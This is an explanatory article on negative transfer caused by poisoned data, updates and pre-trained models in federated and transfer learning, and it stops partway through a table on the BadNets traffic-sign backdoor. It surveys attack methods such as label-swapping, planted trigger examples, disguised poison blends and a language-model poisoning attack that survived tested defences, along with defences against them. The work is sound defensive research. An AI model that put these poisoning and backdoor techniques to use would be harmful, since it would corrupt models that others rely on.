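# Negative transfer from poisoned models and data in federated and transfer learning

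## What negative transfer is and how a poisoned source causes it

Negative transfer happens when learning from an outside source makes a machine-learning model less accurate than if the same algorithm had trained only on the model's own data. The source is where the knowledge comes from, and the target is the learner or task that receives it. Transfer usually helps the target. For example, a hospital with only a few hundred scans may start from a model that another institution trained, and a phone keyboard may improve by learning from other people's phones.

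Researchers noticed negative transfer long before most of them worried about attackers. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first study to 2005, when Rosenstein and colleagues found that transfer between very dissimilar tasks could hurt performance. A source that no one has tampered with can therefore do harm if it is too different from the target. An adversary can also cause harm deliberately with a poisoned source, which is data, a model or a participant altered to change what others learn from it.

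### The three kinds of import, and how adversaries poison them

Transfer learning uses knowledge from one task or dataset to help with another. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, give the example of a factory that wants to forecast demand for each item it makes. Collecting enough sales records for every item would take a long time, so the factory trains its model on records from other organisations with similar products. It can also import a trained model and train it further on its own data.

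Federated learning applies the idea where the data cannot move. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type on their phones, which doesn't much resemble Wikipedia, but that typing is private and ought to stay on the device. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. A server sends the current model to a random subset of the phones. Each phone trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of examples it was trained on, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round. For any one phone, the other phones are the source. The server receives models but never data, so it cannot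 directly check what a phone trained on. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates but leave them outside the scope of the paper.

Knowledge distillation transfers predictions by training a student model, usually a small one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Suppose the teacher looks at a photo of a husky and gives 88% to "dog", 12% to "wolf" and under 1% to "cat". From these probabilities, the student can learn that the photo is close to the boundary between dogs and wolves, which the label "dog" alone would not show. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) names this extra information as the key idea behind the method. Trained networks tend to give their first choice a very high probability, so distillation often flattens the probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a number above 1, called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the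 probabilities for the husky photo become 69%, 25% and 6%. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommends training the student on a weighted average of two objectives, matching the teacher and predicting the correct labels.

Poisoning can enter through any of these routes. Hallaji and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the adversary corrupts training examples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary manipulates the updates or the training objective directly. In the factory's case, a rival could slip invented sales figures into the shared records. In federated learning, an adversarial participant (often called a Byzantine client) doesn't need to corrupt any data, because it can send the server any update it chooses. Some poisoning is meant to make a model worse at everything, while a backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a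 particular trigger. A keyboard with a backdoor might predict words well but recommend one particular shop whenever somebody types a certain phrase.

### The negative transfer gap

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, observed that the field had been using the term without a rigorous definition, and proposed one. Write A for the learning algorithm, S for the source data, T for the target data and R for the expected error on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

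R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source. The negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side. A positive gap means that the import did harm and a negative gap means that it helped, so a negative "negative transfer gap" is good news.

Wang and colleagues explain that both sides of the comparison must use the same algorithm A, which leaves the source as the only difference. If we compared the best possible algorithm with the source to the best possible algorithm without it, negative transfer could never happen, because an algorithm that has the source can ignore it, so the best one can't do worse. Comparing a particular transfer algorithm to the best possible algorithm that uses only target data has two problems. Nobody can measure the performance of the best possible algorithm, and a mediocre algorithm that ignored the source would count as a case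 of negative transfer although it had transferred nothing.

Building a target-only baseline takes some care, because many transfer methods need a source to run. One method Wang and colleagues tested, DANN, trains a network to represent images so that a second network can't distinguish source images from target images. For DANN's target-only baseline, they used the labelled target images in place of the source images, and the unlabelled target images as usual.

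Zhang and colleagues also point out that the gap can't be computed without labelled target data. Papers differ on its sign. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Kabgere and Shylaja SS, 2026) defines each participant's gap as its accuracy when training alone minus its accuracy in the federation, with the same computing budget for both, so a positive gap means harm. *FedeKD* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative number in its tables means harm. From here on, a positive gap means harm.

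### Alone, with an honest source, with a poisoned source

Separating negative transfer from attack damage requires three error rates: the target's error when it learns alone, its error with an honest source, and its error with the same source after poisoning. The negative transfer gap under attack is the error with the poisoned source minus the error alone. Attack damage is the error with the poisoned source minus the error with the honest one. The gap under attack therefore equals the gap with the honest source plus the attack damage. If the honest source would have cut the target's error by 20 points, the attack must add more than 20 points before the target would do better alone. So if a paper reports only the accuracy lost to an attack, readers can't tell whether the victims would have done better learning alone.

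The two measures can differ widely, as one of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows. The task was to recognise 31 kinds of object in photos from an SLR camera. The source was a set of labelled webcam photos of the same kinds of object, and 10% of the target's own training images were labelled. With clean webcam photos, DANN got 99.5% of the test images right. The researchers then corrupted the source, giving each webcam photo a 70% chance of random distortion and, independently, a 70% chance of a random label. Accuracy fell to 73.1%, so the damage was 26.4 points. Yet the gap was −23.6 points, because the same method got only about 50% right without any webcam photos. The gap turned positive, at 1.6 points, when the corruption rate reached 90%. That rate is a poor guide to how much of a source a deliberate attacker would need to control, because an attacker wouldn't pick labels at random.

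Whether a corrupted source causes negative transfer depends on how well the model does with the target data alone. When the target had labels for 30% of its training images, the 70% corruption rate was already enough to cause negative transfer. DANN's accuracy rose to 78.4%, but it would have been about 80% without the webcam photos.

Negative transfer can also occur without an attack. Kabgere and Shylaja SS trained a shared model across six participants, each of which held a different graph, meaning a network of linked items such as papers and their citations. One participant reached 50% accuracy alone but only 22% to 30% in the federation, depending on the optimizer. Its graph had far more links per item than the citation networks in the federation. That may or may not be the cause, because they found no significant effect when they isolated graph structure in a separate experiment. Average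 accuracy across the six participants was 74.5% in one of the federated averaging configurations, so detecting a loss like this one requires comparing each participant's accuracy alone and in the federation.

The gap also misses backdoors, but for a different reason. If the trigger appears in one input in a thousand and the model gets every such input wrong, its error over all inputs rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. Attack damage on ordinary inputs is close to zero, and the gap is about what it would be with an honest source. That is near zero for a target that was gaining little from the import, and well below zero for one that was gaining a lot, in which case the import looks like a success. On inputs that carry the trigger, however, the gap is 90 percentage points if a model trained alone would have got 90% of them right. Evaluating a possible backdoor therefore means measuring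 the gap on both ordinary inputs and inputs with the trigger, and the second measurement requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

### Why the import hurts: two estimates and one weight

The simplest case in which a poisoned source does harm involves a single number. A target wants to estimate some average and has two estimates of it, its own and an imported one. Its own estimate is right on average and has error variance v. The import has an expected squared error of b, and its errors are independent of the target's. The target mixes the two, with weight w on the import and 1 − w on its own estimate. The expected squared error of the mixture is

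(1 − w)²v + w²b.

The expression has no cross term because the target's errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with the import's. The error is smallest when w = v/(v + b), where it equals vb/(v + b), which is less than both v and b. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives the more general formula, which also covers correlated errors. In federated learning, w corresponds to the collaboration level, the weight a participant gives to others' contributions.

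*Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) simulates 500 honest participants whose true averages differ with a standard deviation of 2. Each participant has 20 samples with a standard deviation of 15, so its own average has an error variance of 225/20 = 11.25. Pooling 500 participants leaves almost no sampling noise, so the pooled average that the target imports has an expected squared error of about 2² = 4. With these numbers, the best weight on the import is 0.74 and the expected error is 2.95, roughly a quarter of what the target would get alone.

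If an adversary pushes the import ten units off, b becomes 100. Keeping the weight at 0.74 then raises the expected error to about 55, nearly five times the error of learning alone. Lowering the weight to about 0.10, which suits the new source, would give an expected error of 10.1.

| Source | Weight on the import | Expected error | Negative transfer gap | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning alone) | 0 | 11.25 | n/a | n/a |
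| Honest, b = 4 | 0.74 | 2.95 | −8.3 | n/a |
| Poisoned, b = 100 | 0.74 | about 55 | about +44 | about 52 |
| Poisoned, b = 100 | 0.10 | 10.1 | −1.1 | 7.2 |

The poisoned source is equally bad in the last two rows. Only the weight differs, and that changes the sign of the gap. The harm comes from using a weight that suited the honest source but does not suit the poisoned one.

Under the same formula, for a fixed weight w, negative transfer begins once b exceeds v(2 − w)/w, which is about 19 at a weight of 0.74. At that weight, an adversary who raises b from 4 to 15 triples the target's error, from 2.95 to about 8.9, but the target still does better than it would alone. A target that relies entirely on the import (w = 1) does worse than it would alone once b exceeds 11.25. At a weight of 0.10, the import's squared error could exceed 200 before it did net harm, but a weight that low also gives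 up most of the benefit of an honest source.

All this assumes that b is known, which it normally isn't. The difference between the two estimates is the obvious clue, but it contains all the noise in the target's own estimate, and that noise was the reason for using an import in the first place. Oberst and colleagues, who mainly study how to combine small medical trials with larger observational datasets, show that when the two estimates are independent, estimating the bias of the import is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity. They also cite a classic result that, for a single quantity like this one, no method of combining the estimates can beat the target's own estimate at every possible level of bias.

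A target can still limit its losses by allowing for bias when it weights the source's estimate. If it doesn't, its error grows without bound as the bias grows. Oberst and colleagues plug the observed difference between the two estimates into the formula for the best weight. A source estimate that is far off then gets a weight near zero, and the error stays within a fixed multiple of the error of learning alone, however large the bias. In a simulation with two equally precise estimates, this rule beat the target's own estimate until the bias reached about two standard errors. It did worst at around three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to hurt but still hard to detect. At larger biases, it gave the source's estimate little weight. A competent adversary would presumably aim for a bias in the three-to-five range.

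Nguyen and colleagues use a related idea in federated distillation, giving each training example its own weight. The more a participant's model disagrees with the shared teacher on an example, relative to the rest of the batch, the less the teacher's prediction counts. They designed the method for honest participants with mismatched data, and it has an evident weakness as a defence against poisoning. The weights depend only on how examples compare within a batch, so they average roughly one half however bad the teacher is overall, and a teacher that was wrong about everything would keep about as much influence as a good one.

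### Mean, median and trimmed mean

A federated learning server combines updates from many participants and can compare them with one another. Suppose four honest participants send updates of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for a single parameter, and an adversary sends 50. The mean is 10.84, far from any honest update. Plain averaging gives each participant a weight of one fifth regardless of what it sends, so the adversary could instead send 5,000 and drag the mean to about 1,001. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) notes that a single faulty machine can skew naive aggregation arbitrarily.

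Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Yin and colleagues analyse two such rules, the median and the trimmed mean. The median is the middle value of the sorted updates, here 1.1. The trimmed mean discards a set fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Removing one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is also 1.1. Real models have many parameters, and both rules treat each one separately.

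The mean of the four honest updates is 1.05, so the robust rules are still off by 0.05. Both rules would also have returned 1.1 if the adversary had sent 1.3 instead of 50. Robust aggregation limits the adversary's influence but does not remove it, and an adversary who stays close to the honest values has as much influence as one who sends an extreme value.

Yin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the adversaries' influence can be reduced. Suppose m participants hold n samples each, all from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the participants are adversarial. For a broad class of well-behaved problems, no algorithm can bring the error below the order of (α + 1/√m)/√n. A participant that learns alone has an error of order 1/√n. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the factor α + 1/√m is therefore the share of that error that remains after joining. With 100 participants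 and no adversaries, the share is 0.1. With ten adversaries among the 100, it is 0.2, and recruiting more participants cannot bring it below 0.1 as long as a tenth of them are adversarial. Joining can still greatly reduce a participant's error under those conditions.

The most important of these conditions is that participants' data share a common distribution. Their data usually differ, which the literature calls heterogeneity. An update far from the rest may then come from an adversary or from an honest participant with unusual data, and the median treats the two alike. Kabgere and Shylaja SS note that the designers of such rules had corrupted clients in mind, not legitimate outliers. An honest participant whose updates the rule discards gets back a model that fits the majority's data. If that model is worse than the one the participant could have trained alone, the defence has caused negative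 transfer.

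## Source datasets with corrupted labels or planted examples

A learner that imports a dataset can inspect the individual examples, which a federated learning server can't do. It can drop the ones that seem wrong or give them less weight. To judge the examples, it needs something to compare them with, usually target examples with trusted labels.

### Corrupting a source at controlled rates

Wang and colleagues tested transfer methods on eight pairs of source and target datasets, including the pair in the webcam experiment described earlier. Other pairs used street-view house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target, or 152,000 computer-generated images as the source and real images as the target. They used half of each target's images for training and half for testing, and varied the share of those training images that had labels. They corrupted the images and labels of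 each source as before.

Transfer helped less when the source was product photos from Amazon and the target was the SLR photos. The table gives DANN's negative transfer gap in percentage points.

| Target training images with labels | Clean source | 30% corruption | 70% corruption | 90% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
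| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

When 30% of the target's training images were labeled, clean Amazon photos added only 1.5 points, so a 30% corruption rate was more than enough to cause negative transfer. When half were labeled, even the clean photos did harm. When none were labeled, DANN could only guess among the 31 object classes without the Amazon photos, so even a badly corrupted source helped overall.

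Wang and colleagues attribute negative transfer to three factors: the divergence between source and target, the amount of labelled target data, and the algorithm. They consider divergence the root cause, and their experiments suggest that wrong labels matter more than distorted images. When they distorted every webcam photo but left the labels correct, DANN still gained 6.5 points from the source, with labels for 30% of the target's training images. When they corrupted both images and labels at a rate of 90%, DANN lost 8.2 points. They chose the webcam and SLR photos for this test because the two sets are very similar, so distortion alone might do more harm with other datasets.

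Labelled target data affects negative transfer in two opposite ways. It improves the model trained on target data alone, which makes transfer more likely to do worse by comparison, as in the webcam experiment. But it also helps an algorithm identify which parts of the source agree with the target, which makes negative transfer easier to avoid. DANN's gaps in the table mostly reflect the first effect, because DANN treats every source example as equally useful.

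The gap depends on the algorithm even when the data stay the same. With 70% corruption and at most three labelled target images per class, the average gap over the eight pairs ranged from −2.7 points for GTA, which also learns to generate images, to +4.4 for ADDA. ADDA is a relative of DANN that trains a separate network to represent each dataset. It is better than DANN at making the two datasets look alike, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this makes negative transfer worse when the source is bad.

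### A bound on the target's error

A classic result helps to explain why wrong labels are so harmful. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group of users' email and then gives to a new user. Write R_S(h) for the error of a classifier h on the source and R_T(h) for its error on the target. Then

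R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ,

plus a correction for sampling error that shrinks as the learner collects more unlabelled data.

The first term, R_S(h), is the filter's error on the original users' email, which the learner can estimate from the source data.

The second term, ½d, measures how different the source and target inputs are. Any two classifiers that the learner could have chosen disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The term is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. It doesn't depend on labels, so the learner can approximate it by training another classifier to tell source emails from target emails. The more easily that classifier separates them, the larger d is.

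The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier works well on both, and doing well on the source is no evidence of doing well on the target. Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues note that a learner with enough of it to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need the source.

An adversary who controls the source can raise all three terms, but a learner without target labels could see only the first two increases. Random labels raise the source error, because no classifier can fit them well on fresh data. Strange inputs raise d. Systematically wrong labels can raise λ without changing the other two terms. Suppose the adversary swaps the spam and legitimate labels on every source email, and the new user's email otherwise resembles everyone else's. A classifier can fit the swapped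 labels perfectly, so the source error is 0. The emails themselves haven't changed, so d is also 0. But any classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of the new user's email is wrong on 1 − e of the source, so the two errors add up to 1 and λ is 1. The bound then allows the filter to be wrong about all of the new user's email, which is what would happen if it learned the swapped labels perfectly.

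Ben-David and colleagues also work out how much weight to give the source data when some target data is labelled. Under their bound, once there are more than C/A² labelled target examples, the best weight on the source is zero, however large the source is. Here C measures the complexity of the family of classifiers, and A is the total divergence, which is ½d plus λ plus the sampling correction. With values close to those in their experiments on product reviews (C = 1,601 and A = 0.715), the threshold is about 3,130 examples. If an adversary doubled A, the threshold would fall to about 780, and a practitioner with 1,000 labelled target examples who had been right to use the source should now ignore it. But the practitioner would have to notice that A had risen. In the review experiments, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible, which was reasonable for honest reviews, but a label-swapping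 adversary would violate this assumption.

### The discriminator gate

Wang and colleagues address this by comparing inputs and labels together. A mug photo labeled "stapler" may look like an ordinary target photo, but that combination never occurs in the target domain.

In principle, the right weight for a source pair (x, y), meaning an input x with its label y, is the density ratio P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y): how common the pair is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. With these weights, the expected loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target, provided that the source contains every kind of pair that the target does. Estimating the two densities separately is hard for images, so Wang and colleagues train a discriminator D to output the probability that a pair came from the target. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of pairs from each side, the best possible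 one outputs

D(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / (P_T(x, y) + P_S(x, y)),

and therefore D/(1 − D) = P_T/P_S, which is the weight they wanted. A correctly labelled mug that is three times as common in the target as in the source would get D = 0.75 and a weight of 3. A mug labelled "stapler" might get D = 0.02 and a weight of about 0.02.

The discriminator trains alongside the classifier. The classifier's loss at each step is the sum of its loss on the labelled target pairs and its weighted loss on the source pairs. The weights are held constant when the classifier updates, because otherwise the network could lower its loss by shrinking them instead of classifying better. The discriminator also trains on the unlabelled target images, with a blank in place of the label, to learn what target inputs look like.

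Wang and colleagues added this gate to six deep-learning methods and tested each on the eight pairs at a corruption rate of 70%. The gate reduced the number of combinations with negative transfer from 35 of 48 to four, and the largest remaining gap was 0.8 points. The gap changed most, from +13.5 to −9.3, when ADDA used clip art as the source for ordinary photos. For DANN with the Amazon photos at 90% corruption, the gate changed the gap from +28.4 to −0.9 when 30% of the target's training images had labels.

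Without labelled target data, the gate changed DANN's average accuracy on the Amazon task by only 0.1 points, compared with 14.6 points when 30% of the target's training images had labels. This is expected, because without labels the discriminator had no target pairs to learn from.

The researchers also compared the gate with an oracle that removed every corrupted example. At 30% corruption and with 10% of the target images labelled, plain DANN got 54.3% right, the gated version 60.7% and the oracle version 85.4%. The gate prevented negative transfer but achieved only about a fifth of the oracle's improvement over plain DANN. At 70% corruption, where only about 9% of the source is free of both kinds of corruption, the gate did slightly better than the oracle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the oracle discarding some corrupted examples that still contain useful information.

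These tests used random corruption. A deliberate attacker could make the discriminator's task harder, for example by mislabelling only the kinds of object for which the target has very few labelled examples.

### Poisoning a source when the target has no labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target data has inputs but no labels. DANN was designed for this setting. Like many later methods, it learns a representation in which the classifier does well on the source and the source and target inputs look alike. This approach reduces the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound and relies on λ staying small.

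Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, show that aligning the source and target inputs can match the wrong classes. In one of their examples, each dataset has two clusters of points on a plane. The source's positive examples are at the top and its negative examples at the bottom, while the target's positive examples are on the left and its negative examples on the right. The learner has to project all the points onto a line so that the two datasets overlap. Depending on how it tilts the line, either the left or the right target cluster lands with the top source cluster. Both solutions classify the source and align the inputs equally well, so the learner could distinguish them only with target labels. In simulations, it reached each solution about half the time, and the target error was below 0.1% for one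 and about 33% for the other.

Their theoretical result is a lower bound on the target's error:

R_T(h) ≥ M − R_S(h) − D₁.

R_S(h) is again the source error. D₁ is the distance between the two sets of inputs after the network has represented them. M is how much the correct labels of source and target disagree for inputs that the network represents in the same way, averaged over the source or the target, whichever gives the larger figure. Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound can be large without harm, but a large lower bound guarantees harm. If a learner achieves a source error of 0.02 and a distance of 0.05, and M is 0.9, the target error must be at least 0.83. The learner can measure the source error and the distance but not M, and reducing them raises the lower bound toward M.

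To test this on real methods, Mehra and colleagues added a small number of mislabelled images to the source dataset. In the digit experiments, they labelled each poisoned image as the next digit, so ones were labelled as twos and twos as threes. They limited the number of poisoned images to 10% of the size of the target dataset.

When the mislabelled images came from the source, DANN's accuracy on USPS after learning from MNIST (both are sets of handwritten digits) didn't fall, because there were enough correctly labelled source images of the same kind to outweigh the poison. When the mislabelled images came from the target, accuracy fell from 92% to 1%. The classifier learned that target-style ones are twos, and the method then aligned all the target's ones with the source's twos. The second attack requires the adversary to have images from the target and to know what they show.

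The table gives accuracy on USPS at different poison rates for four methods. CDAN is a version of DANN whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions. MCD finds target images on which two classifiers disagree, and SSL aligns the datasets by training the network on a second task with both, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

| Poison, as a share of the target dataset's size | DANN | CDAN | MCD | SSL |
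|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 63.5% | 90.5% | 22.7% | 65.9% |
| 4% | 28.4% | 90.2% | 2.4% | 30.8% |
| 6% | 7.3% | 42.9% | 2.6% | 21.3% |
| 8% | 1.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 7.8% |

CDAN's accuracy held up well until about 4% poisoning and then collapsed. At 10% poisoning, all four methods did worse than random guessing, which would get about 10% of digits right. They still separated the digits from one another but mislabeled most of them.

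Mehra and colleagues report attack damage, but one can estimate the gap because a learner with no labels can only guess. For DANN at 10% poison, the damage was 91 points and the gap was about +9. At 4% poison, the damage was 64 points, but the gap was about −18 because 28% accuracy is still better than guessing. The gap was also negative on some of the photo tasks. With SLR photos as the source and Amazon photos as the target, CDAN's accuracy fell from 71% to 11%, which is still above the 3% or so expected from guessing among 31 kinds of object. A negative gap is not very informative in this setting, because almost any model does better than a learner with no labels.

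Without target labels, however, the learner cannot compute the gap or the accuracy loss. After a successful attack on DANN or CDAN, the source error is low and the two datasets are well aligned, as they are when training works. The attack on MCD, by contrast, is visible in a plot of the representation. When Mehra and colleagues made one, the ten digits formed twenty clusters because the method had failed to align the two datasets. For any of these methods, labelling even 20 target images would probably reveal the problem, since a model with 92% accuracy would get about 18 right and one with 1% accuracy would most likely get none.

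Inspecting the source for images that don't belong might also catch the attack, so the researchers tried to disguise the poison. They blended each target image faintly into a source image of the same class and gave the blend a wrong label. With MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, blends containing 10% of the target image reduced MCD's accuracy from 90% to 7%, while CDAN still had 89% accuracy with blends containing 30%. In a smaller experiment with only threes and eights, they left the labels correct and altered the images slightly to make the model misclassify one chosen target image. This also worked, more easily when they started from target images than from source images, but it had little effect on the other target images.

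### Weighting whole sources by their discrepancy from trusted data

A learner often imports data from many sources and needs a way to tell which are trustworthy. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the learner has a small trusted dataset from the target task. They compare each source with this dataset to assign the source a single weight.

Their comparison uses the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a classifier's error on the source and its error on the trusted data, across all classifiers available to the learner. Since errors depend on labels, the discrepancy can detect swapped labels, which d cannot. If every label in a source is swapped, a classifier that gets all the trusted data right gets all of that source wrong, and the discrepancy is 1. To estimate the discrepancy for a task with two classes, the researchers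 flip the labels of one dataset, merge it with the other and train a classifier on the result. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the discrepancy.

Let dᵢ be the discrepancy of source i, mᵢ its number of examples and wᵢ its weight. The algorithm chooses weights that are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢdᵢ + c √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first part is small when the weight goes to sources that resemble the trusted data. The second part is small when the learner spreads the weight over many examples, which reduces sampling noise. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the learner picks it by cross-validation on the trusted data. The trusted data can be one of the sources, with a discrepancy of 0. The learner then uses only the trusted data if c is very small and merges all the sources if c is very large.

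Suppose a learner has 100 trusted examples, 100 examples from an honest source with a discrepancy of 0.1 and 100 from a poisoned source with a discrepancy of 0.5. With c = 2, the objective comes out as follows:

| Weights (trusted, honest, poisoned) | Discrepancy part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (learning alone) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (merging everything) | 0.200 | 0.115 | 0.315 |
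| 0.69, 0.31, 0 (best) | 0.031 | 0.151 | 0.182 |

The poisoned source gets no weight. At the minimum, each source's weight is proportional to its size times the amount by which its discrepancy falls below a cutoff, here 0.18, and sources above the cutoff get zero weight. If an attacker kept the poisoned source's discrepancy down to 0.15, the source would get a weight of about 0.10. A restrained attacker therefore keeps some influence, as with the robust aggregation rules in the previous section.

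Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on honest sources. The task was to classify Amazon reviews of one product as positive or negative, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 other products. Training on the trusted reviews alone gave an average error of 30.1%. Merging all the reviews raised it to 31.2%, a small case of negative transfer, while the weighted method lowered it to 28.9%. Two robust rules that combined separately trained models by taking a median did worse than merging, with an error of 32.9%, 2.8 points higher than training on the trusted reviews alone. A median represents the typical product, but the learner needed a model for one particular product.

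For the second test, the researchers split 37,322 animal photos into 60 groups of 500, left the rest for testing, and trained models to recognise each of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. One group was trusted and the other 59 were sources. They deliberately corrupted varying numbers of sources in one of six ways, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colour channels. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighted method did significantly better than learning alone in 442 of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and it was never significantly worse. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as learning alone in every combination. The median rules performed reasonably well when fewer than half of the sources were corrupted but failed beyond that point. The weighted method doesn't need most sources to be clean, because it compares each source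 with the trusted data and not with the other sources.

A small trusted dataset makes the discrepancy noisy, because a flexible classifier can find large differences between two uncorrupted samples by chance. Konstantinov and Lampert used simple linear classifiers, for which 100 trusted reviews were enough. They also propose letting each source compute its own discrepancy when its data are private. A dishonest source could report a falsely low number, so they suggest running the calculation on secure hardware.

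### Several sources and no trusted data

If the learner has no trusted data, it can still compare the sources with one another. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, analyse N sources with m examples each. The honest sources draw from the target distribution, and an adversary replaces the data of a fraction α of the sources with arbitrary data. Their filter calculates the discrepancy between every pair of sources and keeps a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold. The learner then trains on the data from all the sources that were kept.

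Honest sources with enough examples resemble one another, so they all pass the filter. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, a corrupted source that passes must resemble at least one honest source. Training on that source can't do much harm, because any classifier has nearly the same error on it as on honest data.

This argument depends on keeping the sources separate. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that any method that first merges all the data can fail, even if it then trains robustly. For every such method, there is a task with a perfect solution on which an adversary can keep the error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data the learner has. This bound is about 3% when a fifth of the sources are corrupted (α = 0.2). With the filter, the error approaches the best possible as the number of examples per source grows.

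Whether the filter also protects against negative transfer depends on how many sources the adversary controls. Let s(m) be a limit on how far any classifier's error on m examples can be from its true error, which typically shrinks like 1/√m. A participant that trains alone on its own clean data is guaranteed an error within about 2s(m) of the best possible. With the filter, k honest sources and a fraction α of all sources corrupted, the guarantee is about 2s(km) + 6α·s(m). The ratio of the second guarantee to the first is 1/√k + 3α, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 sources, two of them corrupted, the ratio is 0.54, so sharing data nearly halves the guaranteed excess error. With four corrupted it is 0.85. With seven it is 1.33, so the guarantee is worse than for learning alone, even though the theorem still applies because α is below a half. These are worst-case figures with constants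 that the researchers didn't try to minimize, so the real break-even point may be at a higher α.

Adding more sources can't make up for having too few examples in each. Konstantinov and colleagues show that, if a fraction α of the sources is corrupted and each source has m examples, an adversary can keep the error above α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, no matter how many sources there are. When each source has few examples, clean sources differ by chance, so a corrupted one can go undetected.

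The guarantee also assumes that the honest sources share one distribution. In the Amazon experiment they didn't, and a filter that relies on the majority could have thrown out the most relevant products.

### Planted triggers

Filtering whole sources offers little protection against backdoors. If an adversary replaces 1% of a source's examples with planted ones, the error of any classifier on that source changes by at most one percentage point, and so does the discrepancy. In the example above, the honest source's discrepancy would rise from 0.10 to at most 0.11, and its weight would fall from 0.31 to 0.29. Accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't reveal a backdoor either, and the trigger can be as small as one altered pixel, according to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025).

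Finding planted examples therefore requires examining training examples individually. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study a system that recognises spoken commands. Their attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the recordings of one command and relabels them as another command. The defence learns a representation of all the recordings without using their labels, so the false labels can't distort it, and then uses clustering to filter the training data. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%.

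Other recent defences differ in what they assume the learner has. *SCR* (2026) uses a small set of clean labelled examples to detect images planted by a malicious contributor, much as Konstantinov and Lampert use trusted data to judge whole sources. The learner doesn't need to know the trigger, the poison rate or whether there has been an attack. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes the learner has a third-party dataset and no clean examples. It changes how the model trains to try to stop the trigger from working while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. All three papers study ordinary supervised training, not domain adaptation, where the target's inputs differ from the source's even without tampering. A filter that looks for unusual examples could have more trouble in domain adaptation, because honest source examples may look unusual too.

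Some poison may also be impossible to filter out by checking examples one at a time. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including one in which another model paraphrased every training example.

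## Poisoned pre-trained models retrained for a new task

A learner that downloads a trained model usually gets none of the data behind it, so it has no examples to filter. Hallaji and colleagues point out that the platforms hosting such models often have weak rules and hold several variants of the same network, which makes it easier for an adversary to offer an altered copy. Some of the poison may survive when the learner retrains the model for its own task, even if the learner's own data are clean.

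### From US to Swedish traffic signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested this with traffic signs. They trained a clean network to recognise three types of US sign (stop signs, speed limits and warnings) and a backdoored network to misread any sign with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The clean network classified 90.0% of ordinary US signs and 82.0% of those with the square correctly, compared with 86.4% and 1.3% for the backdoored network.

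They then adapted both networks to recognise five types of Swedish sign, as a user who had downloaded them might. The early layers detect visual features such as edges and shapes, and the last three layers combine those features into a decision. Gu and colleagues left the early layers unchanged and trained the last three from scratch on clean photos of Swedish signs.

| Source network | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the square |
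|---|---|---|
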